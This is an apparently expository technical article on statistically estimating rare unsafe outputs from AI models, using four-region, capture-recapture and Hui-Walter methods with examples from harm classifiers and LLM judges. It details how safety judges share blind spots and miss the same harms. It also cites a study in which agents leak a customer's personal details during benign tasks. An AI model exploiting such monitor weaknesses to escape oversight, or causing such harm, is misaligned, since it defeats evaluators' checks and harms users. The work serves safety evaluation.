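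That error assumes exact independence, which this sample can hardly test with only 20 extreme outputs. If 0.5% of extreme outputs have the prompt feature, as independence implies, there is a 90% chance that none of the 20 has it. Even if 14% had it, there would be a 5% chance of finding none. The combination would then occur 2.8 times per million instead of 0.1.

Mixing harmless and unsafe outputs can also be enough to make the proxies dependent. Suppose the proxies are independent within each class, one of the 20 extreme outputs is unsafe, and half of all unsafe outputs have the prompt feature. The unsafe output contributes 0.5 to the expected number of joint cases, and the 19 harmless ones contribute about 0.1. The total of 0.6 is six times the estimate, but the evaluator would have a 45% chance of seeing no joint case.

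The result is also not an unsafe-output rate, because a detailed reply to a user with a grudge might be something safe, such as a plot summary of a detective novel. To estimate harm, the evaluator would have to multiply 0.1 by the share of these outputs that are unsafe, but there are no examples from which to measure that share.

### Harm that both detectors missed

We can also restrict the four regions to unsafe outputs and use the two proxies as detectors. A is then the number of unsafe outputs that both detectors find, B the number that only the first finds, and C the number that only the second finds. The unknown count is D, the unsafe outputs that both miss. If the detectors are independent among unsafe outputs:

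D = B × C / A

Adding the four counts together gives the total:

A + B + C + D = (A + B) × (A + C) / A

Ecologists use this formula to count animals, a method called capture-recapture. They might catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 80 fish they catch have marks, the first catch probably included about a quarter of the fish, so the lake holds about 100 × 80 / 20 = 400. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (You, van der Laan and colleagues, 2021) calls this version the Lincoln-Petersen estimator.

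Factory inspection is closer to the problem of finding unsafe outputs. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, explain why one inspector is not enough to estimate the defect rate. An inspector who finds 30 defects might have found all of them or only half of 60. With two independent inspectors, the overlap between their findings shows how many defects each one misses.

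Gadrich and Katriel also found a way to estimate the total when nobody has recorded the overlap. Their method needs only the number of defects that each inspector found in each item. The two numbers tend to rise and fall together, because an item with many defects gives both inspectors more to find, and this covariance (a measure of how two quantities vary together) estimates the missing overlap:

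defects per item = (mean count of inspector 1) × (mean count of inspector 2) / covariance

The formula was tested in simulations where items had an average of ten defects and the two inspectors found 40% and 70% of them. With 500 items, the estimates averaged 10.09, with a standard deviation of 1.00. An evaluator who had only daily totals from two safety teams could try the same calculation, but the formula assumes a constant underlying rate. A day with many attacks would raise both teams' totals, which would increase the covariance and make the estimate too low.

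A study by You and colleagues shows how much a capture-recapture estimate depends on assumptions about independence. They studied records of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, from a community of about 6,000 people in southwestern China. Three surveillance systems had found 302 cases between them in 2004. Under different assumptions about how the systems overlapped, the estimated share of cases already found ranged from 89% to 99.7%, and the estimated number of people missed ranged from 36 down to one.

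### Two judges on the same scenarios

*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides data from two language-model judges that can illustrate the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The system looks for situations in which an AI agent causes harm while carrying out a harmless request. For example, an agent might summarise a billing dispute as asked, then post a customer's personal details to a channel that outsiders can read. The researchers tested four agents on 250 scenarios each, using simulated online services.

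Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol independently judged the records. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the four agents under test. A judge counted a scenario as harmful only if it found that material harm occurred, that the cause was plausible and that the user's requests were benign. The last column below applies the Lincoln-Petersen formula to the published percentages.

| Agent tested | Opus 5 finds harm | GPT-5.6 Sol finds harm | Both | Either | Estimated total |
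|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.0% | 23.6% | 19.6% | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.8% | 39.6% | 31.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8% | 22.4% | 18.0% | 33.2% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.4% | 19.6% | 7.6% | 28.4% | 42.3% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol was the agent, both judges flagged 49 scenarios as harmful, Opus 5 alone flagged 66, and GPT-5.6 Sol alone flagged 10. The estimated number of harmful scenarios that both missed is 66 × 10 / 49 = 13.5. Adding this to the 125 scenarios that at least one judge flagged gives 138.5, or 55.4% of 250. The usual formula for the standard error, √((A + B)(A + C)·B·C / A³), gives about 6 scenarios, or 2.5 percentage points.

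This calculation assumes that neither judge ever raises a false alarm, so whenever the judges disagree, one of them must have missed real harm. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is especially sensitive to this assumption. Claude has the lowest share of scenarios flagged by both judges and the lowest share flagged by at least one, yet its estimated total is higher than DeepSeek's because the judges agreed on only 19 of the 71 scenarios that at least one of them flagged. The true rate is about 42% if every disagreement was a miss, but 7.6% if every disagreement was a false alarm and every agreement was correct. Jung and colleagues used the stricter figure for their main results and say the comparison measures sensitivity to the choice of judge, not the judges' accuracy.

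The judges may also have missed some of the same harms, because they read the same records and applied the same criteria. If both judges tend to catch the obvious harms and miss the subtle ones, the overlap will be large and the estimate of D will be too low.

The harm rates are high because the researchers designed the scenarios to produce harm, and they say nothing about ordinary use. With rare harms, false alarms would ruin the estimate. Suppose that ten outputs in a million are unsafe, and that two detectors each catch 90% of them and wrongly flag 1% of harmless outputs. Each detector flags about 10,009 outputs. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 108, of which 8 are unsafe. The formula then gives:

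10,009 × 10,009 / 108 ≈ 927,000

The evaluator would conclude that 93% of outputs are unsafe. Nearly all the flags are on harmless outputs, so the formula estimates the size of the harmless class instead. A trusted reviewer could avoid this error by checking every flagged output, but would have to check about 19,900.

### Allowing for false alarms

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate false-alarm and miss rates together without knowing who has the disease. They use the results of the same two tests in two populations with different disease rates. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) and *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) apply this method to machine-learning classifiers.

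In the notation used so far, detectors 1 and 2 have detection rates d₁ and d₂ and false-alarm rates a₁ and a₂, and a population has an unsafe-output rate r. If the detectors are independent within each class, the share of outputs that both flag is:

r·d₁·d₂ + (1 − r)·a₁·a₂

The first term is for unsafe outputs and the second is for harmless ones. The shares that only one detector flags have the same form, except that d is replaced by 1 − d and a by 1 − a for the detector that raises no flag.

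One population is not enough to solve these equations. Its two-way table has four counts, but they add up to the sample size, so only three are free to vary. The five unknowns are two detection rates, two false-alarm rates and r. A second population adds three free values and only one unknown, its own unsafe-output rate. That makes six values and six unknowns, for which Hui and Walter give an exact solution.

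*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's three assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, the tests must have the same error rates in both, and the tests must be independent given disease status. For an evaluator, the third assumption means that the proxy scores must be independent of each other among harmless outputs and, separately, among unsafe ones.

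Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One population came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from a sanatorium in Missouri.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |
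| **Rate from Hui-Walter** | 2.7% | 71.7% |
| **Rate from Lincoln-Petersen** | 5.3% | 72.3% |

The two methods almost agree for the sanatorium, where most people had the disease. In the school district, Lincoln-Petersen gives twice the rate that the other method does, even though Hui and Walter estimated false-alarm rates of only 0.7% for Mantoux and 1.6% for Tine. True cases were so rare there that a few false alarms doubled the estimate.

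Hui and Walter checked their results against tests on 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. The Mantoux test had missed 3.0% of these patients and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the model's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. The check was not fully independent, because the patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data. Hui and Walter also suggest that assuming independence is reasonable for tests that work on unrelated principles, such as an X-ray and a blood test, which makes two skin tests an awkward example.

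Every solution also has a mirror image in which the labels "healthy" and "diseased" are swapped. In the mirror image of the tuberculosis result, 97% of people in the school district have the disease and the tests come out negative for almost all of them. The data fit both solutions equally well, so the analyst has to reject one by assuming that the tests are better than chance. This assumption is easy to make for a rare harm, because the alternative is that nearly every output is unsafe.

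Similar disease rates cause a more serious problem, because the second table then repeats the information in the first. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of schistosomiasis in African livestock, was originally designed to use live animals and animals at abattoirs as its two populations. The observed rates were similar, so the study combined the groups and relied partly on prior assumptions about the accuracy of one of the tests.

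The X-AgentRed judgements can show what happens when error rates change between populations. If we treat GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 as the two populations, the Hui-Walter equations give harm rates of 53% and 12%, compared with 66% and 42% from Lincoln-Petersen. They also give false-alarm rates of 6% for Opus 5 and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By these estimates, many of the disagreements about Claude Opus 4.8 were false alarms.

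But the estimate for GLM-5.2 changes with the agent we pair it with, when it should stay the same. It rises to 68% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and falls to 44% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and both solutions include a negative false-alarm rate. Of the six pairs of agents, only GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 give rates that all lie between 0 and 100%. Chance could explain part of this, since there were only 250 scenarios per agent. The judges' error rates probably also varied between agents, because X-AgentRed generated separate scenarios for each one and some harms are harder to recognise.

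The Hui-Walter equations also connect the excess in A to the total rate. For any one population, they imply:

share flagged by both − (share flagged by 1) × (share flagged by 2) = r(1 − r)(d₁ − a₁)(d₂ − a₂)

The left-hand side is the excess over what independence among all outputs would predict. When unsafe outputs and false alarms are both rare, the right-hand side is approximately r·d₁·d₂, which is the total rate multiplied by s. An evaluator can therefore estimate the excess from ordinary traffic and the detection rates from a second population with many unsafe outputs, perhaps replies to jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). Neither population would need labels, but the evaluator would have to assume that each proxy detects unsafe outputs equally well in both. That seems unlikely for a proxy based on a prompt feature, such as whether the prompt names a poison.

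A third detector can take the place of a second population. Three detectors divide one population into eight groups, which gives seven free values for seven unknowns (three detection rates, three false-alarm rates and r). As with two detectors and two populations, no free values are left to test the assumptions.

A fourth detector leaves room to model some dependence between detectors. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* (Kadane, 2026) analyses four tests for chlamydia, two of which look for the bacterium's DNA in similar ways. Kadane allows those two to depend on each other and assumes independence everywhere else, which gives 11 unknowns for 15 free values. An evaluator with four classifiers could do the same for two that share a base model or a set of instructions. Choosing which tests to group still requires knowledge of how they work,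 and Kadane warns that a different grouping could give rather different results.

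## How dependence between the proxies biases the estimate

Kadane could let two of the chlamydia tests depend on each other because four tests gave more counts than the model otherwise needed. The four-region estimate has no extra counts, so any dependence between the proxies biases it.

### The dependence factor

Choi and Oh write the joint distribution of two measures, x and y, as the product of their separate distributions and a correction:

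P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y) × [1 + ε(x, y)]

If the measures are independent, ε is zero everywhere. Where ε is positive, the two values occur together more often than independence predicts. Averaging ε over a region gives a single number for that region, Σ. The harmless count in A is then N·p·q·(1 + Σ_A) instead of N·p·q, and the counts in B, C and D change in the same way. Dividing A × D by B × C cancels N, p and q, which leaves the dependence factor:

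κ = (A × D) / (B × C) = (1 + Σ_A)(1 + Σ_D) / [(1 + Σ_B)(1 + Σ_C)]

Rearranging gives the true count in A:

A = κ × B × C / D

Most of the effect comes from A because A is much smaller than B or C. If the overall rates p and q stay fixed, 60 more harmless outputs in A mean 60 fewer in each of B and C. That changes A by 30%, but B by only 0.6% and C by 0.3%.

In the running example, the evaluator found 260 outputs in A and predicted that 200 were harmless. If κ is 1.3 among harmless outputs, the true number of harmless outputs in A is 1.3 × 200 = 260, and A contains no unsafe outputs. Even a κ of 1.08 would reduce the excess by 16, as much as its statistical error.

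A κ of 1.3 is also hard to notice, because 2.6% of high-scoring harmless replies come from prompts with the feature, compared with 2.0% of low-scoring ones. The correlation between the two flags is only 0.004. Physicists find errors of a similar size. When Choi and Oh simulated collisions that produce top quarks, using the number of jets and the number of jets from bottom quarks as their two measures, the standard four-region prediction was off by 18%. An 18% error in a prediction of 200 would be 36 outputs, more than half of the excess.

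### How a mixture of topics creates dependence

A shared topic can make two proxies dependent, just as snow can make two commuters late on the same day. Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 harmless outputs, of which 90,000 answer ordinary prompts and 10,000 answer prompts on a sensitive subject such as medication. Each proxy flags 1% of the ordinary outputs and 20% of the sensitive ones, and the proxies are independent within each group.

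| | Ordinary | Sensitive | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (both fire) | 9 | 400 | 409 |
| B (output score only) | 891 | 1,600 | 2,491 |
| C (prompt feature only) | 891 | 1,600 | 2,491 |
| D (neither fires) | 88,209 | 6,400 | 94,609 |
| **B × C / D** | 9 | 400 | 66 |

The formula is exact within each group. For the pooled data, it predicts 66 joint cases, but there are 409, so κ is 6.2. An evaluator who didn't know about the two groups would report 343 unsafe outputs when there are none.

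The size of this effect follows from a short formula. Let w be the share of outputs on the sensitive subject, let p₁ and q₁ be the rates at which the proxies fire on them, and let p₀ and q₀ be the rates for the rest. Then:

share with both − (share with high score) × (share with feature) = w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₀)(q₁ − q₀)

Here that is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.19 × 0.19, or about 325 outputs in 100,000. The right-hand side has the same form as the Hui-Walter expression for unsafe outputs, r(1 − r)(d₁ − a₁)(d₂ − a₂). A harmless but sensitive topic can therefore change the four counts in the same way as a class of unsafe outputs, so we cannot distinguish the two from the counts alone.

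Even an uncommon topic can bias the estimate. In the running example, suppose 1,700 of the million harmless outputs concern medication, and each proxy fires independently on 20% of them. This group alone would create a false excess of about 60.

Length can have the same effect as topic. A long prompt is more likely to contain any given keyword. If long prompts also tend to get long replies, the classifier has more text that could trigger it. Both proxies would then fire more often in long conversations, even when the topic is the same.

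### How the prompt affects the output score

Physicists can sometimes justify independence from the way they collect their data. Kasieczka and colleagues give as examples measurements from different parts of a detector and properties of particles that form independently. An evaluator who uses a prompt feature can't justify independence this way, because the model writes every reply in response to the prompt. The evaluator therefore needs to explain why the feature could change the reply without changing the chance of a false alarm.

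Data from Microsoft show how closely harm in a reply can correlate with harm in the prompt. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) studied 1,250 prompts that trained annotators wrote to cover four kinds of harm. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt with content filters off, and people labelled the prompts and replies separately. The table applies the four-region formula to the paper's counts. The two measures are whether the prompt was harmful and whether the reply was harmful.

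| Kind of harm | Prompt and reply both harmful | Four-region estimate | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 24 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Self-harm | 12 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Sexual | 47 | 1.5 | 32 |
| Violence | 19 | 2.9 | 6.5 |

The counts are small, but even for hate the 95% interval for κ runs from about 2.8 to 10.9. The annotators wrote far more harmful prompts than ordinary users would. That alone doesn't distort κ, because including more harmful prompts of the same kind doesn't change an odds ratio. But κ could still differ in real traffic if users' harmful prompts are unlike the annotators'.

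These figures combine harmful and harmless replies, but the excess in A depends only on κ among harmless replies, which could be much closer to 1. Still, a prompt can raise the score of a harmless reply in several ways. *GLiGuard* (2026), a study of a safeguard classifier, found that the main cause of false alarms was trigger words used without harmful intent. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 329 mistakes that language-model graders made on replies, 233 of which were false alarms. They attributed 43.5% of the mistakes to overreaction to particular words and 47.1% to educational or explanatory framing. A question about poisons is likely to get an answer that contains trigger words and is framed as an explanation.

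Sometimes a reply copies words from the prompt. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.1 repeated a sentence about armour-piercing ammunition from the prompt, adding only a comma. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), harm classifiers tend to overrate harmless replies that only repeat the prompt.

A classifier may also read the prompt. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested a commercial safety judge called Jev. They instructed it to evaluate only the reply, but its input also included the user's prompt. If a mention of poison in the prompt raises the score of any reply, the two proxies partly measure the same text.

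### Judges that make the same mistakes

An evaluator could drop the prompt feature and use two classifiers instead. Their errors would have to be independent, and research on language models gives little reason to expect that.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models. A Google model and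 a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

These figures can't be converted into κ. Two judges that can only answer "harmful" or "harmless" always agree when both are wrong, so the evaluator needs to know how often both are wrong. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring this by having 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings that served as the correct answers, because a mistake in a human rating counts as an error for both models.

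Similarity between the judge and the model it evaluates can also bias the scores. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark open-ended answers to 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A harm judge might similarly miss the mistakes of a closely related chatbot.

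More recent studies measured joint errors directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify the logical relationship between pairs of sentences. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. Kohli calculated that the panel provided as much information as about 2.2 independent judges, using the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges with an average correlation of ρ. Hard questions could also make judges fail together, as sensitive topics do. But difficulty, as measured by disagreement among 100 human annotators, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Human disagreement may be a poor guide to which questions are difficult for language models.

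Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better response in each pair. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right 91 to 93% of the time on a general benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 there and 0.60 on 300 pairs from a safety dataset.

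A given correlation causes more damage when errors are rarer. If two judges each make errors at rate e, and their errors have correlation ρ, they are wrong together more often than independence predicts by a factor of:

1 + ρ(1 − e)/e

With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, this factor is 7.4. Hossain and colleagues measured 7.7 for the three large models. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.1 would make joint false alarms about 11 times as common as expected under independence. Correlations from these benchmarks may not carry over unchanged to false alarms in chatbot traffic, but much smaller ones would be enough to swamp the excess.

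Correlations can also be higher when the task is unpredictable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Forecasters who all consider an event unlikely will be wrong in the same direction if it happens, so this result probably overstates how similar the models' judgements of harm would be.

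Lee and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, because they tested harm classifiers on replies with human labels. Of 267 harmful replies, Jev confidently passed 30 as safe and Llama-Guard-3, an open classifier from Meta, passed 29. Both classifiers missed the same 15 replies, compared with about 3 expected if their misses were independent.

Here the capture-recapture estimate can be compared with a known answer. We count a reply as detected by a classifier unless the classifier confidently passed it. Both classifiers detected 223 of the harmful replies, Jev alone detected 14, and Llama-Guard-3 alone detected 15. The formula predicts that both missed about 1 (14 × 15 / 223), but they missed 15, so the dependence factor is about 16. The estimated total is only 5% too low, at 253 instead of 267, because the classifiers found most of the harmful replies. With weaker classifiers, the same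 dependence would bias the total more.

Some of the shared misses may be borderline cases. In a separate audit of replies from a model in training, Lee and colleagues' two annotators often disagreed about what was harmful. Their agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jev had confidently passed ten of the audited replies that were harmful according to the final human label, and two more capable judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one of them.

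The same experiment provides little evidence about dependence between the proxies on harmless replies. In 1,342 such replies, Jev raised no confident false alarms and Llama-Guard-3 raised four, too few to estimate κ. By the rule of three, Jev's false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.22%, or about 2,200 per million.

### Zero correlation and distance correlation

Two raw scores can be dependent even when their correlation is zero, so an evaluator who checks only the correlation can miss the dependence completely. Suppose there are 900 harmless outputs, 300 each from short, medium and long prompts. The classifier gives a high score to every reply to a short or long prompt and a low score to every reply to a medium one, so the prompt's length determines the score. But if we code the lengths as −1, 0 and 1, the correlation between length and score is exactly zero, because the score falls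 and then rises by the same amount.

Now let the prompt feature be "long". Region A contains the 300 long prompts, B contains the 300 short ones, C is empty, and D contains the 300 medium ones. The formula predicts 300 × 0 / 300 = 0 harmless outputs in A, but A actually contains 300.

Distance correlation, which Kasieczka and colleagues use in their work on the four-region estimate, does detect this kind of dependence. It compares the distances between outputs. If outputs that are far apart on one measure also tend to be far apart on the other, the measures are dependent. Take three outputs at random, with values (x, y), (x′, y′) and (x″, y″), and let E stand for the average over all such draws. The squared distance covariance is:

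dCov²(x, y) = E[|x − x′|·|y − y′|] + E|x − x′|·E|y − y′| − 2E[|x − x′|·|y − y″|]

Dividing the distance covariance by √(dCov(x, x)·dCov(y, y)) gives the distance correlation. It lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only if the measures are independent. In the prompt-length example, it is 0.56.

For the excess in A, the evaluator would have to calculate distance correlation among harmless outputs only. A small value does not make the estimate safe. For two yes-or-no flags, distance correlation equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, so the κ of 1.3 that explained the whole excess would again appear as 0.004. Distance correlation also averages over all outputs, most of which are ordinary, and the dependence may differ at extreme scores.

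### Which way the estimate errs

If κ is above 1, the formula underestimates the unknown count. Whether this makes the model look more or less safe depends on how the evaluator uses the estimate.

| Quantity | Class in which κ is above 1 | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe excess in A | harmless outputs | too high |
| Combination too rare to have been seen | all outputs | too low |
| Unsafe outputs that both detectors missed | unsafe outputs | too low |

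The excess is too high because the evaluator calculates it by subtracting the predicted harmless count, which is too low, from the total in A. The other two estimates use the predicted count directly, so they are too low by a factor of κ. In the earlier example, the estimated rate of detailed toxin instructions for a user with a grudge was 0.1 cases per million, or about 100 a day at a billion queries a day. If the dependence were as strong as Hu and colleagues' counts imply for hate, the true figure would be about 550 a day.

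Dependence among unsafe outputs also affects how we estimate the total rate from the excess in A. With the earlier detection rates of 80% and 50%, the estimated total is 150 if we assume independence, but the true total is 120 if every unsafe output with the feature also has a high score. Positive dependence among unsafe outputs therefore makes this estimate too high, although it makes the capture-recapture estimate too low.

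All these errors reverse when κ is below 1, which can happen if the model refuses many prompts that have the feature. Suppose the model in the running example refuses half of the harmless prompts that mention a poison, and refusals never get a high score. Region A then contains about 100 harmless outputs instead of 200. With the same 60 unsafe outputs, the count is 160, but the formula still predicts about 201. The evaluator would find a shortfall of 41 and could conclude that A contains no unsafe outputs.

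A different classifier could shift κ in the opposite direction. *HarmMetric Eval* reports that ChatGLM, used as a judge, often labelled safe replies as harmful when they warned the user or redirected the conversation. If the model being tested gives such replies mostly to prompts about poisons, a classifier with this error would add harmless outputs to A and create a false excess.

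## Ways to reduce, correct or bound the dependence

An evaluator who suspects that κ differs from 1 can try to remove the dependence or correct for it. Both require extra information, such as topic labels or outputs known to be harmless. Without that information, the evaluator can still report how the estimate changes with κ.

### Splitting the outputs by topic

In the mixture example, a sensitive topic made the proxies dependent, and the formula predicted 66 joint cases in the pooled data when there were 409. If the evaluator knows which outputs concern the sensitive topic, the remedy is to apply the formula to each group separately and add the results:

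891 × 891 / 88,209 + 1,600 × 1,600 / 6,400 = 9 + 400 = 409

Statisticians call this stratification. It works here because the proxies are independent within each group, so all the dependence came from mixing the groups. The pooled prediction has a smaller sampling error than the stratified one, about 2 compared with about 15, but it is wrong by 343.

Stratification needs a topic label for every output, and some labels will be wrong. If a topic classifier recognises 80% of the sensitive outputs and puts the rest in the ordinary group, the formula predicts 320 joint cases in the sensitive group and 16 in the ordinary one, or 336 in total. These imperfect labels still remove most of the false excess, which falls from 343 to 73.

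Each group also has to contain both prompts with the feature and prompts without it. If the topic is "questions about poisons" and the feature is "mentions a poison", nearly every prompt in the group has the feature. Regions B and D are then almost empty, so the prediction is mostly noise. A broader topic such as health would work better.

The evaluator should group outputs by something that precedes both proxies, such as the topic or length of the prompt. Grouping by a consequence of the proxies can create dependence. For example, suppose a company sends an output to a human reviewer whenever either proxy is high. Among the reviewed outputs, region D is empty, so the formula divides by zero, even if the proxies are independent across all traffic.

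Some dependence may also remain within a topic. Among questions about medication, for example, those about overdoses probably raise both proxy scores more than those about side effects. Finer groups would reduce this dependence, but each would contain fewer outputs. According to *Improvement and generalization of ABCD method with Bayesian inference*, physicists already make separate four-region estimates in bins of a third measure, although they do this to use more than two measures.

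### Estimating κ from neighbouring regions

An evaluator who doesn't know what causes the dependence may still be able to measure it near A and assume that it continues into A. Choi and Oh developed this approach, called the extended ABCD method. The simplest version divides one proxy into three bands instead of two. The invented counts below include only harmless outputs. Regions C and D of the running example are split into a middle and a low score band.

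| Output score | Feature high | Feature low | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | A: 260 | B: 9,800 | 2.65% |
| Middle | 2,085 | 90,200 | 2.31% |
| Low | 17,715 | 880,000 | 2.01% |

The evaluator wants to predict the 260 from the other five counts. The ordinary formula merges the middle and low bands and predicts 200. But the ratio of outputs with the feature to those without it rises by 15% from the low band to the middle one. If it rises by another 15% from the middle band to the high one, the prediction is:

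A = B × (middle ratio) × (middle ratio / low ratio) = 9,800 × 2.31% × 1.15 = 260

This is Choi and Oh's formula for five comparison regions, rearranged. It allows κ to differ from 1 but assumes that κ is the same between the high and middle bands as between the middle and low bands. If the ratio rose by 30% instead of 15% in the last step, A would contain 294 harmless outputs and the evaluator would report a false excess of 34. That could happen with a classifier that gives its highest scores mainly to replies containing particular words.

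With both proxies in three bands, there are nine regions, eight of which predict the ninth. The grid contains four overlapping two-by-two blocks, each with its own κ. Choi and Oh's formula for this case amounts to:

κ (block containing A) = κ₁ × κ₂ / κ₃

Here κ₁ comes from the block one band lower in score, κ₂ from the block one band lower in the prompt feature, and κ₃ from the block one band lower in both. An evaluator would need a prompt feature with at least three levels, such as the number of dangerous substances the prompt names. Choi and Oh assume the dependence is weak and changes slowly between bands.

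The version with five comparison regions predicted the total background to within 5% in a test on a million simulated collisions that produced top quarks, while the ordinary formula was off by 18%. CMS used nine regions in *Search for soft unclustered energy patterns* (2026), a search for hypothetical events that release many low-energy particles. In simulation, the extended method reduced the prediction error from 25% to 2% in one part of the search and from 20% to 5% in another. CMS had chosen the boundaries between regions to make the error small in simulation, so the improvement may be smaller in real data.

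The correction makes the prediction less precise. In the example above, it raises the sampling error from 2.5 to about 12, mainly because the formula squares the ratio in the middle band, which has only 2,085 outputs with the feature. When data are sparse, physicists sometimes fit a smooth trend instead of relying on single bands. In *Search for soft unclustered energy patterns in proton-proton collisions* (2026), CMS calculated a correction in each of many narrow bins and fitted a straight line to the results, giving more weight to the more precise bins. It used the line to get the correction for the last bin, which had no upper limit. In *Search for emerging jets in pp collisions* (2025), ATLAS also subdivided two comparison regions and calculated their ratio in each part. Its prediction was off by 3% in a separate set of data.

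Unsafe outputs inflate the extended method's prediction more than the ordinary method's. Adding 100 unsafe outputs to region C raises the ordinary prediction by 1. If those outputs have middle scores, the extended prediction rises by 26, which would hide almost half of an excess of 60. Unsafe outputs that narrowly miss the score threshold are likely to have middle scores.

### Training the proxies to be independent

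Another option is to build proxies with little dependence in the first place. Kasieczka and colleagues do this with a neural network in their method, ABCDisCo. A network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures how badly it classifies the training examples. ABCDisCo adds a penalty for dependence. If one proxy is a fixed measure x and the network learns the other, f, the loss is:

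L = L_class(f) + λ × dCorr²(f, x)

The second term is the squared distance correlation among background events only. The number λ sets how heavily the loss penalises dependence. This version is called Single DisCo. In Double DisCo, the network learns both proxies, f and g:

L = L_class(f) + L_class(g) + λ × dCorr²(f, g)

If λ is zero, both scores tend to become the same classifier, so they are completely dependent. A very large λ makes them independent but may leave them useless for finding the signal, so the experiments covered a range of values.

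Kasieczka and colleagues first tested the methods on artificial data with three measures. Among background events, the first two measures had a correlation of −0.8 and the third was independent of both. They kept the first as a fixed proxy and trained a Single DisCo score on the other two. Because the score had to be independent of the proxy, it made no use of the second measure, even though that measure helped to distinguish signal from background. They prove that this was unavoidable, since any score that used the second measure would depend on the first. Double DisCo could divide the information between its two scores more freely. When the thresholds kept at least half of the signal, it performed almost as well as a single classifier that used all three measures.

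A harm classifier could lose information in the same way. If the fixed proxy is whether the prompt mentions a poison, the classifier may have to ignore anything in the reply that reveals whether it did. Some of that content probably helps to identify dangerous instructions. Double DisCo would learn both scores rather than fix the prompt feature in advance, but the evaluator would then lose a feature that people can easily interpret.

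Kasieczka and colleagues also tested the method on two million simulated jets, half of them from top quarks. They compared Single DisCo and Double DisCo at thresholds that kept 30% of the signal and gave background predictions accurate to within 10%. Double DisCo removed more background and left less signal in the comparison regions. To stabilise the predictions at strict thresholds, they added a second penalty, calculated only on background events in the upper half of both scores. An evaluator of rare harms would probably need a similar penalty.

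The third test was a reconstruction of an ATLAS search for squarks, hypothetical partners of quarks. With ATLAS's hand-chosen proxies, the normalised contamination R was between 40% and 80%, enough to hide about the same share of an excess. Both forms of DisCo reduced the contamination and removed more background than the hand-chosen proxies did. Double DisCo gave much lower contamination than Single DisCo, but did not remove more background.

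### Penalising the prediction error

A small distance correlation does not guarantee an accurate prediction for A. CMS therefore added a third term to the loss in *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation* (2025), which introduces a method called ABCDisCoTEC. The term measures the failure of the four-region formula directly:

L_error = [(A × D − B × C) / (A × D + B × C)]²

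Dividing the top and bottom by B × C gives [(κ − 1)/(κ + 1)]², so the term is zero only when κ is 1. When κ is 1.3, the term is 0.017. For the same κ in the running example, the squared distance correlation between the two flags would be only about 0.00002, because nearly all outputs are in D.

Networks learn from gradual changes in the loss, but a count jumps by one when an event crosses a threshold. CMS replaced each hard threshold with a steep but smooth curve, so that an event close to the boundary counts partly in both regions. It also chose new thresholds at random for each batch, to stop the network from making the formula work at only one pair of thresholds.

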